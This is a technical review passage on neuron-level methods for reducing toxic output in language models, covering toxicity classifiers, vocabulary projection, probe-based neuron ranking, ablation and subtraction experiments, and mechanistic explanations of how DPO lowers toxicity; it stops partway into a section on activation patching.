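# Neuron-level methods for removing toxic behaviour from language models: vocabulary projection, learned ablation masks and static localization

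## How a toxic unit can be found, changed and tested

Neuron-level detoxification methods change a small part of a language model's internals so that it writes fewer insults, slurs and threats. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It learns abusive language from the web pages in its training data and can produce it even when the prompt is harmless. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) sampled 25 continuations per prompt from each of five pretrained models, including GPT-3. Between 44% and 60% of the prompts scored as non-toxic led to at least one toxic continuation, depending on the model.

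Ordinary remedies for toxic text include filtering the training data, blocking bad outputs, and fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of better behaviour. Neuron-level methods instead assume that particular components contribute to toxic text, and that a researcher can find and weaken them while leaving the rest alone. Some researchers prefer these methods because of fine-tuning's drawbacks. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) point out in *Whispering Experts* that fine-tuning needs suitable data and more computation and can harm unrelated abilities. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) argue in *Circuit Breaking* that it leaves the model free to memorise the bad examples instead of losing the behaviour.

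Finding, changing and testing a toxic unit requires access to the model's weights, so the experiments use open models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Falcon-40B and Llama-3.1-8B. These models are old, and mostly small, compared with those in commercial use in late 2026.

### What counts as toxic

Most of this work takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, opened in 2017. A comment is toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. The service scores a short text between 0 and 1. Gehman and colleagues treat that score as a probability and call a prompt toxic above 0.5. On this reading, a text scored 0.9 is more likely to be toxic than one scored 0.6, but not necessarily more severe. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute this reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Jigsaw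 normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real collection of text, so the scores do not correspond to how common or how severe the abuse is.

The experiments mainly use two text datasets. For RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues took 25,000 web sentences from each of four bands of toxicity score and cut every sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, which the tested model continues with up to 20 tokens. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts are toxic themselves. The dataset's two metrics are the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. GPT-2 scored 0.75 and 88% on toxic prompts, and 0.51 and 48% on the others.

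Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that drew at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 from each of their five unmodified models. Many were already toxic, while others were innocuous but ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) and *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) both test on a "challenge" subset of 1,199 prompts that elicit extremely toxic text. Results on this subset reflect near-worst-case behaviour and are weak evidence about ordinary use.

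The other collection, Jigsaw, consists of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The version that Lee and colleagues use has 561,808 comments. Researchers mostly use the comments to locate toxic units and the prompts to test what happens after changing those units. Suau and colleagues, for instance, rank neurons using only 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments.

Perspective API is still running as of early December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will stay active until December 31, and Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February. Once it closes, nobody will be able to repeat measurements that relied on it. Repeating them was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues recount that rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version cut the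 number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%.

Instead of Jigsaw's Perspective, Li and colleagues and Yang and colleagues score outputs with Detoxify, an open classifier. Suau and colleagues use a classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model suited to classifying text, and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 between it and Perspective (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). Neither classifier is fully independent of Jigsaw. Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

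Toxicity scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers may use different scoring tools. Unmodified GPT-2 Medium scores 0.453 on the 1,199 challenge prompts in Lee and colleagues' work, which uses Perspective, and 0.545 in Yang and colleagues' work, which uses Detoxify. That gap is larger than some of the methods' effects, so comparisons within one paper are much more reliable.

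A deeper worry is that classifiers become less reliable once a method has succeeded. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective with their own judgement and found 88% agreement on 100 human-written documents, but 80% on 100 GPT-2 outputs. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had people rate the output of strongly detoxified models. Most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were false alarms. In their most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". They tested data filtering and steering methods, not changes to neurons, but the flaw is in the classifier, so it probably affects tests of neuron changes too.

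### Neurons, keys and values

The models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to this vector. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

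Neuron-level methods mostly target the MLP, because its output splits neatly into contributions from single neurons. Leaving out bias terms and normalisation, for a residual stream $\mathbf{x}$,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}).$$

Neuron $i$ has a key vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, both fixed once training ends. The dot product of the key with the residual stream is large when the two point in similar directions. An activation function $\sigma$ turns that product into the neuron's activation $m_i$, and the layer adds $m_i\mathbf{v}_i$ to the residual stream. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 of these neurons in each of its 24 layers, or about 98,000 in all.

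The terms "key" and "value" come from Geva and colleagues, who conjectured in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that each key captures a pattern in the input and its value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. This is useful for detoxification because the direction in which a neuron pushes can be read from the weights without running the model. The input affects only the size and sign of the push.

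Newer models complicate this somewhat. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested gated linear units (GLUs), in which a neuron's activation is the product of two terms. In the variant SwiGLU,

$$m_i = \mathrm{Swish}(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}) \times (\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is an additional input vector and $\mathrm{Swish}(z)$ is $z$ times its sigmoid, a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $z$ for large positive ones. The layer now has three weight matrices where the older design had two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the total size constant. The gated layers predicted text slightly better. Shazeer had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU.

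Yang and colleagues show that a gated layer is still a sum of value vectors scaled by activations, so the same methods apply. Strong activations are always positive in the older design, but they can be negative in a gated layer because the second factor can be strongly negative. The neuron then subtracts its value vector from the residual stream, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Weaker negative activations occur even without gates, since GPT-2's smooth activation function can output small negative values. Yang and colleagues found negative average activations in about half of the neurons of three gated models, and in 87% of those of GPT-2 Medium.

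A toxic-looking value vector is not enough to show that a neuron contributes to toxic text, because the neuron's activation can be negative. If the vector points towards swearwords, a negative activation directly makes swearing less likely, and deleting the neuron would make the output more toxic.

### Why one neuron can serve several purposes

Many neurons in this decomposition are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. Deleting such a neuron removes its useful functions along with the harmful one. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents features as overlapping directions, so one feature spreads over many neurons and one neuron takes part in many features.

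How far this goes is in dispute. In their review of the debate, Gerstner and Schütze describe a middle position on which features correspond to small combinations of neurons, including combinations of just one. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is, as the title indicates, fairly favourable to neurons. (Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that researchers train to separate overlapping features.)

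A model may represent different kinds of toxicity in different directions. Yang and colleagues extracted three main directions from the value vectors of 128 toxic-leaning neurons in GPT-2 Medium, corresponding roughly to curse words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another, so suppressing such a neuron could reduce one kind of toxic language and increase another.

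### Locating units and changing them

Every method first locates toxic units and then changes them. Distinguishing these steps helps explain a poor result, which can come from choosing the wrong units or from changing the right ones too much.

There are three main ways of locating units:

- Vocabulary projection compares a neuron's value vector with the vectors that the model stores for its tokens, to see which words the neuron promotes.
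- A learned ablation mask assigns each component a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts toxic text badly and ordinary text still well.
- Static localization selects units once, from the unmodified model's activations on labelled text, for example by how well each neuron's activation separates toxic from non-toxic sentences.

The unit can be a connection between components instead of a neuron. Li and colleagues treat GPT-2 Small as 158 large components (the input, the output, attention heads and whole MLP layers) joined by 11,611 connections, and remove some of those connections. Cutting one leaves a component's other connections intact, which is how they address polysemanticity.

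Once the units are known, several changes are possible. For a single neuron they look like this:

| Change | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The neuron adds nothing |
| Mean ablation | The neuron adds its value vector times its average activation, whatever the input |
| Damping | The neuron adds $\alpha m_i \mathbf{v}_i$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 |
| Subtracting a vector | All neurons work as before, and the researcher subtracts a fixed toxic direction from the stream |

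Zero ablation may not be neutral. If a component's output is rarely near zero, setting it to zero gives later layers an unusual input. Li and colleagues suggest that the component's average output better represents missing information, but concede that averages can also produce combinations that never occur in normal operation. Damping avoids some of this by letting part of the signal through. Subtraction does not target a particular neuron, though the subtracted vector may come from one. One of the vectors that Lee and colleagues subtract from the last layer's residual stream is a single neuron's value vector.

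Researchers can apply these changes while the model runs or write some of them into its weights. For example, halving a neuron's value vector has the same effect as halving its activation on every input. Suau and colleagues rescale the weights that feed the activation function, which is not quite equivalent to rescaling the activation when that function is curved. With either weight change, the model needs no more computation to run than the original.

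### Two measurements and a control

A model that produces gibberish can easily get a low toxicity score, because gibberish is rarely offensive. Li and colleagues trained one comparison model solely to predict toxic text badly. Its average toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.015, but its loss on ordinary web text rose from 4.264 to 15.287, and it no longer produced sensible language.

Each experiment also needs to measure how much the change damages the model's general language ability. The usual measure is perplexity on ordinary text such as Wikipedia, which rises as the model predicts that text less well. Some papers report its logarithm, so the perplexity of 21.7 that Lee and colleagues give for GPT-2 Medium is the same result as the 3.08 that Yang and colleagues give. Both papers also report an F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's continuations and real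 Wikipedia text. Suau and colleagues add common-sense reasoning tasks. Li and colleagues also measure loss on ordinary text that follows a toxic passage, since a model could stay fluent in general but lose that fluency after toxic input.

An average score, such as perplexity on Wikipedia, can also hide damage to a model's predictions on text by or about particular groups. When Welbl and colleagues filtered toxic documents out of a model's training data, its predictions worsened most on text about marginalised groups and on tweets in African-American English.

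Finally, a disturbance of similar size might have lowered toxicity whichever units were changed. Applying the same change to randomly chosen units tests this. Suau and colleagues did so on MPT-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, using five random selections of neurons. Damping random neurons raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged, whereas damping the neurons they had selected reduced toxicity by a factor of up to 2.3.

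## Reading neurons through the words they promote

Vocabulary projection locates toxic neurons from a model's weights alone. A researcher multiplies a neuron's value vector by the token embeddings, the model's stored vectors for its tokens, and gets one score per token. The neuron promotes the highest-scoring tokens most when its activation is positive. If many of them are slurs, the neuron is a candidate for removal. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) developed this reading into a method in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They used it to make GPT-2 less toxic by strengthening harmless neurons, without changing the harmful ones.

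### From the logit lens to single neurons

The technique started with the residual stream. After its last layer, GPT-2 multiplies the stream by the token embeddings to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied this multiplication at earlier layers and called it the logit lens. The intermediate scores often made sense, though very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Partway through the network, GPT-2's best guess for the rest of "We train GPT-3, an aut" was "oreceptor", which later layers corrected to "oregressive".

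The lens depends on layers sharing a coordinate system. If a model rotated its vectors between layers, it could still compute the same output, but the lens would show gibberish. According to nostalgebraist, layers tend to keep a common coordinate system because each one adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and because training favours many small changes over a few large ones. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to vectors that a researcher adds, so a push towards a token at an early layer may survive to the last one. They also note that some models, such as Llama-3-8B, store separate vectors for reading tokens in and for scoring them at the end. Projection on such a model must use the scoring vectors.

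*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* projected value vectors, rather than the residual stream, onto the vocabulary. For each neuron in a 16-layer model, it compared the top token in this projection with the token that followed the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. The 2022 paper looked for a common theme among a neuron's top tokens, a looser test than matching the exact next token.

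### How one neuron changes a word's probability

Let $\mathbf{e}_w$ be the embedding of word $w$. Reading a probability from the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ takes a dot product, an exponential and a division:

$$p(w \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{x})}{Z(\mathbf{x})}, \qquad Z(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_u \exp(\mathbf{e}_u \cdot \mathbf{x}).$$

The numerator is the word's unnormalised probability, and $Z$ makes the probabilities of all words add up to 1. Now neuron $i$ adds its value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, scaled by its activation $m_i$. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the word's score becomes

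$$\mathbf{e}_w \cdot (\mathbf{x} + m_i \mathbf{v}_i) = \mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{x} + m_i\,(\mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{v}_i).$$

The exponential turns the sum into a product:

$$\exp\big(\mathbf{e}_w \cdot (\mathbf{x} + m_i \mathbf{v}_i)\big) = \exp(\mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{x}) \times \exp\big(m_i\,(\mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)\big).$$

The neuron therefore multiplies each word's unnormalised probability by $\exp(m_i\,(\mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{v}_i))$. The term $\mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$, which Geva and colleagues call the static score, depends only on the weights. Computing it for the whole vocabulary gives the neuron's word ranking. The dynamic coefficient, $m_i$, depends on the input and is the same for every word.

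Suppose the static score of a swearword is 2. With an activation of 1.5, the factor is $\exp(3)$, or about 20. If the word started at a probability of 1% and the neuron left all other words alone, it would end at about 17% rather than 20%, because $Z$ grows too. With an activation of −0.1, the factor is $\exp(-0.2)$, or about 0.82, so the same neuron slightly suppresses the swearword.

GPT-2's activation function never falls below about −0.17, so the neuron in the example could reduce the swearword's unnormalised probability by at most about 29%. Activations in gated layers have no such lower limit.

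The derivation needs three qualifications. First, a positive exponent always raises a word's unnormalised probability, but its final probability still falls if the neuron raises competing words more. Second, the formula ignores that GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before scoring tokens. Geva and colleagues compared each value vector's top 30 tokens with and without normalisation and found an average overlap of 64.5%, against roughly zero for random vectors. This supports the word lists more than the exact factors, because the real factor also depends on the size of the rest of the stream. Third, the formula describes the neuron's effect on the scores at its own layer, but later layers also use the neuron's output and may amplify or cancel it.

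A single neuron also contributes little to a layer's output. Geva and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution as the size of its activation multiplied by the length of its value vector. The ten strongest neurons together typically accounted for around 5% of the layer's total contribution.

### What people found in the word lists

To test whether the lists are meaningful, Geva and colleagues showed graduate students in language processing the 30 top-scoring tokens of each sampled value vector. The students looked for patterns covering at least four tokens, described each one and classified it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). The study sampled ten random neurons per layer from the 12-layer GPT-2 (120 in total) and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text (160 in total). Because WikiLM's vocabulary contains many names, its annotators could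 also classify patterns as names.

| Vectors | Top tokens that fit a pattern, GPT-2 | Top tokens that fit a pattern, WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors of single neurons | 37% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |

Some lists were very clear. One GPT-2 neuron promotes "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi", and another promotes relative pronouns such as "which" and "whose". But these percentages are shares of tokens, and in GPT-2 nearly two thirds of the top tokens fitted no pattern. The random vectors are an important control because people find patterns in noise, and any four related words among 30 were enough to count as a pattern. The gap between real and random vectors was wider for semantic patterns alone. In GPT-2, the students assigned 24.9% of the tokens from real value vectors to a semantic pattern, compared with 4% of those from random vectors.

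Geva and colleagues think these rates are underestimates because the annotators saw rare words and word fragments without context. The annotators also labelled the summed output of whole MLP layers. Excluding patterns of punctuation and very common words, 11.8% of GPT-2's tokens fitted a pattern for these summed outputs, compared with 36.7% for single neurons. This is a good reason to read neurons separately, although it does not show that each neuron has only one function.

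### Turning up harmless neurons in GPT-2

The detoxification experiment rests on a finding about how words win. Geva and colleagues looked at moments when an MLP layer of the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium either moved the eventual prediction into first place or knocked the leading word out of it. For each such word they computed $m_i\,(\mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$ for the layer's ten strongest neurons. Words that rose to first place had an average score of 1.3, and their highest single score averaged 8.5. Words that lost first place had an average score of only 0.1. They mostly lost because the neurons pushed other words past them, not because any neuron pushed them down. (The last two layers are an exception, with some strongly negative scores.)

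If a model produces words because its neurons promote them, promoting harmless words should make toxic ones less likely. Geva and colleagues searched the top 30 tokens of all value vectors for words such as "safe" and "peace" and chose ten neurons whose lists looked coherent. This took less than five minutes. The ten neurons, about 0.01% of the model's total, lie between layers 14 and 23. One promotes "peaceful, stable, healthy, calm", and another promotes forms of "thank" and "apologise". Even these hand-picked lists include words that don't seem to fit, such as "Compact" and "cart" in the list with "safe" and "safer".

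They then set the activation of all ten neurons to 3, a high value for this model, whatever the input. This resembles mean ablation with a much larger constant, and it gives the network a fixed push towards polite words at ten places.

The experiment had three points of comparison:

- An automatic version of the method replaced the hand-picking. Perspective API scored each neuron's top 30 tokens as if they were a text, and Geva and colleagues drew ten neurons at random from those scoring below 0.1.
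- Self-debiasing adds text to the prompt that encourages toxic completions, notes which words become more likely and lowers their probability.
- A word filter stops the model from producing any word on a banned list.

The test used the 1,225 hardest RealToxicityPrompts, with Perspective as the judge. The first three columns of results give the share of continuations that scored above 0.5 for three of the six attributes tested:

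| Model | Toxicity | Threat | Identity attack | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 58.5% | 16.4% | 16.8% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked neurons | 30.8% | 6.0% | 8.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten automatically picked neurons | 52.7% | 13.3% | 15.3% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | 16.3% | 14.7% | not given |

Using the hand-picked neurons cut toxicity by 47%, which the paper's abstract gives as "almost 50%". Self-debiasing cut it by 37% and the word filter by 20%. The filter barely affected threats, probably because a threat needs no banned word. The hand-picked neurons raised perplexity by 17%, compared with 10% for self-debiasing. Since Geva and colleagues report only one activation setting, it is unclear which method would reduce toxicity more at equal perplexity.

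The automatic version is the closest thing to a control. It also set ten neurons with inoffensive word lists to 3, but toxicity fell by only 10%. This suggests that promoting safety and courtesy matters more than promoting inoffensive words in general. However, the automatically chosen neurons also raised perplexity less, so the effect may have been smaller because they disturbed the model less. The experiment could have settled this by setting ten neurons with an equally coherent but irrelevant theme, such as food, to a strength that gave the same perplexity.

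The experiment is only indirect evidence about toxic neurons. It shows that a researcher can pick neurons by their word lists and change the model's behaviour in the expected direction. But Geva and colleagues did not switch off any toxic neurons, so it does not show that particular neurons cause toxic text. They also scored the output only with Perspective, and a model that inserts "thank" and "safe" into its sentences might lower its score without becoming much less hostile. They warn that the method makes toxic text less likely without eliminating it, leaves what the model has learned in place and needs more work before real use.

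### What a word list misses

Someone still has to decide which word lists are toxic. Lee and colleagues rank neurons with a toxicity probe, then use projection to read the top-ranked ones. One of the value vectors they list promotes obscenities. Another promotes "disgrace, shameful, coward, unacceptable", words that appear in insults but also in ordinary political argument, so projection cannot show whether that neuron should be removed.

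Careful reading is also slow. The annotators in the 2022 study needed 8.5 minutes per neuron, so GPT-2 Medium's 98,000 neurons would take about 14,000 hours. Searching for keywords is much faster but finds only neurons whose lists contain the chosen words.

Interpreting these projections can now be automated. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens of each projection and had it describe the concept. They used two tests to compare these descriptions with ones written from the sentences that activate a unit most. The input test checked whether new sentences matching the description activated the unit more than unrelated sentences did. In the output test, they raised the unit's activation, had the model generate text, and had a judge model use the description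 to pick that text from three candidates.

Descriptions based on vocabulary projection did worse on the input test than those based on activating sentences, but better on the output test. For 2,560 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71.2% of the projection descriptions passed the input test, compared with 85.6% of those based on activating sentences. Detoxification needs the advantage on outputs, but output scores were modest, reaching only 45% to 50% for units in MLP layers, where guessing would give 33%.

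A word list is derived only from a neuron's value vector, so it shows which words the neuron promotes but not when, how often or how strongly it fires. A neuron whose list is full of slurs may rarely fire, and removing it would then achieve little. A neuron may also promote violent words in harmless contexts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a unit that promotes the concept of war but responds mainly to sentences about business and competition, where it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who read only its word list might delete it as a source of violent language.

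Because projection ignores activations, it can find units that a sample of text never triggers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 sparse autoencoder features that had appeared inactive, using the features' descriptions and top tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those from MLP layers. A method that selects neurons by their activations on labelled comments would miss any toxic neuron that those comments do not activate.

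Projection is least reliable in early layers. The early study that found a near-zero match rate in layers 1 to 10 of the 16-layer model suggested that lower layers may not use the same coordinates as the output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for two model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It attributes this to representational drift, in which the same feature may have a different direction in different layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that projection predicts a unit's effect on the output worst in early layers and improves with depth.

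This seems to conflict with the 2022 annotations, in which people found themes at every depth, but the two kinds of study probably measure different things. An early neuron's top tokens may have a clear theme even though the many later layers change its effect on the output. An early neuron with a toxic-looking list is therefore a weaker candidate than a late one with the same list.

Finally, the top of the list may show only one of a neuron's concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, observe that neurons with a single clear concept strongly affect a few tokens and barely affect the rest. Their method, ROTATE, searches for a direction with this property close to the neuron's weight vector. It then masks the tokens that stand out and searches again, up to 50 times. Each direction it finds is a "vocabulary channel" with its own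 word list. In Gemma-2, simply reading further down the ordinary list, by repeatedly taking the top tokens and masking them, did no better than chance at describing what activates a neuron.

The channels seem to be separable. Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel from a value vector and prompted the model to put the remaining vector into words. The removed channel's tokens became 87% to 90% rarer, while removing a different channel made them slightly more common. In principle, a researcher could remove the slurs from a neuron and keep its other functions. However, they tested randomly chosen neurons and did not measure toxicity in the edited model's output.

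## Ranking neurons with a toxicity probe, and what those neurons explain

With a toxicity probe, researchers can give each neuron a single score instead of reading word lists. The probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's internal activations to tell toxic from non-toxic text, and its weight vector serves as a toxicity direction. Researchers can then rank neurons by how closely their value vectors align with that direction. In 2024, Lee and colleagues ranked the neurons of GPT-2 Medium this way and used the ranking to explain how fine-tuning makes the model less toxic. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation on four models and found that the top-ranked neurons account for less than a quarter of the reduction in toxicity.

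### From labelled comments to a ranking

Lee and colleagues trained their probe on 90% of the Jigsaw comments and kept 10% for validation. They ran each comment through GPT-2 Medium, took the residual stream in the last layer and averaged it over the comment's tokens, which gives one vector $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ of 1,024 numbers per comment. In the form that Yang and colleagues use, the probe is

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \bar{\mathbf{x}}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\mathbf{t} \cdot \bar{\mathbf{x}} + b).$$

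Training adjusts the vector $\mathbf{t}$ and the number $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. Lee and colleagues' probe classified 94% of the validation comments correctly.

That figure is less impressive if most comments are harmless. If nine in ten were, a classifier that called every comment harmless would reach 90% accuracy. A bigger limitation is that a probe shows only that the information is present. The last layer could clearly encode that a comment is abusive without the model using that information to choose its next word.

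To find toxic neurons, Lee and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the probe vector and every value vector:

$$\cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{t}) = \frac{\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{t}}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{t} \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity between a neuron's value vector and the probe direction is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It does not depend on the value vector's length or how often the neuron fires, so a neuron that rarely fires can rank first. Using it for neurons in the middle of the network also means comparing them with a direction learned at the end, which only makes sense if the layers share a coordinate system.

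They kept the 128 highest-scoring vectors, about 0.13% of the total. The cut-off is arbitrary, but they tried other sizes and got similar results. Projecting the vectors onto the vocabulary confirmed that several promote abusive language. One neuron in layer 19 promotes swearwords plus "garbage" and "trash". Others promote "delusional, hypocritical, arrogant, nonsense" or "whining, idiots, stupid, smug", and one promotes sexual terms. The examples they print come from layers 12 to 19 of 24.

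To find common themes among the 128 vectors, Lee and colleagues stacked them into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the matrix each accounts for. The first direction mixes swearwords with insults such as "losers". The second and third are mostly sexual, and the third is noticeably gendered, which they attribute to the dataset and the model. When Yang and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same model, their second direction contained mild insults instead. The directions therefore probably depend on details of the probe and are not fixed categories of toxic language.

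### Subtracting a toxic direction

To check that these vectors matter for what the model writes, Lee and colleagues subtracted one of them from the last layer's residual stream while GPT-2 was generating text:

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} - s\,\mathbf{u}.$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the chosen vector and $s$ sets the strength. They picked $s$ so that perplexity was close to that of a model fine-tuned with DPO, which makes it possible to compare toxicity scores at similar levels of damage to language modelling. All rows below use the 1,199 challenge prompts and toxicity scores from Perspective.

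| Vector subtracted | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| Probe vector | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 |
| Value vector of the layer-19 neuron | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 |
| First singular vector | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 |
| None, model fine-tuned with DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |

The probe vector cut toxicity by 46%, the single value vector by 33% and DPO by 54%. If toxicity involves many neurons, a direction built from the whole residual stream should reduce it more than a single neuron's vector, as it did here. The table doesn't include an unrelated vector of the same strength, so it doesn't show how much of the drop any disturbance would have caused.

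The subtraction takes the same amount of $\mathbf{v}_i$ out of every token's vector at the end of the network, whether or not the neuron fired, so none of these interventions switches a neuron off. Zero ablation of the layer-19 neuron would instead remove $m_i\mathbf{v}_i$ in layer 19, which is almost nothing on a token where the neuron was silent. Very little processing is left after the subtraction, so in practice it is close to a soft word filter. Ignoring normalisation, it lowers the score of each word $w$ by about $s\,(\mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$, a fixed penalty that is largest for the words at the top of the neuron's list.

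The subtraction also seems to act as a filter in the sample outputs. After it, GPT-2 continued "Holy" with "Cow!" instead of a swearword, and "Grail" was among its next choices. It continued "You are such a piece of" with "work". For "So I'm starting to think she's full of", it replaced the swearword with "it", which leaves the insult intact.

The experiment supports the claim that the vectors encode toxic language, but it is much weaker evidence that the corresponding neurons produce toxic text in the unmodified model.

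### The first explanation of DPO

Lee and colleagues' main interest was in what fine-tuning does to these neurons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred ($y_+$) and one rejected ($y_-$). For a prompt $x$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right),$$

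where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls when the preferred continuation gains probability, relative to the original model, compared with the rejected one.

They built 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output. They generated the rejected continuation with PPLM, which shifts a model's activations during generation towards text that a chosen classifier recognises. They used the toxicity probe as the classifier, so DPO trained the model away from text generated to score highly on the probe. Some agreement between the probe's direction and DPO's changes is therefore built into the experiment. Yang and colleagues trained all four of their models on the same pairs.

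After DPO training on about 6,000 pairs, the validation loss had stopped improving. The weights had barely moved, and every parameter group, including the keys and value vectors of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Yet the model now swore much less. Lee and colleagues took 295 prompts that had made GPT-2 produce one particular swearword and applied the logit lens at every layer. In the original model, the word's probability rose most at certain MLP layers, and after DPO it rose far less.

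DPO lowered the toxic neurons' average activations on the challenge prompts. Each neuron's key defines a region of the residual stream's space in which the neuron becomes active, and DPO shifted the stream so that it tended to fall outside the toxic neurons' regions.

The shift came from tiny weight changes spread over the earlier layers. Most value vectors in those layers had moved in the opposite direction to the residual stream. They still produced the shift because most GPT-2 neurons have a slightly negative activation at any given moment, which reverses the direction of the change. If DPO adds a small vector $\mathbf{d}$ to a value vector and the neuron's activation is −0.1, the stream moves by $-0.1\,\mathbf{d}$. Thousands of these small movements add up to the observed shift. Lee and colleagues suspect that the weight changes are so small and widely spread because training penalises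 departures from the original model.

On this account DPO does not remove the toxic neurons but bypasses them. Since they remain in the model, the toxic behaviour can return.

Lee and colleagues observed that the toxic value vectors survive and that their activations fall. They inferred that the model becomes less toxic because of this fall. But a shift in the residual stream could also lower the scores of toxic words without involving the toxic neurons, and measuring activations cannot separate the two effects.

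### Patching the toxic neurons alone

Yang and colleagues used activation patching to separate the routes. In the original model, they set the activations of the toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO works by dampening toxic neurons, this should reproduce most of its effect.

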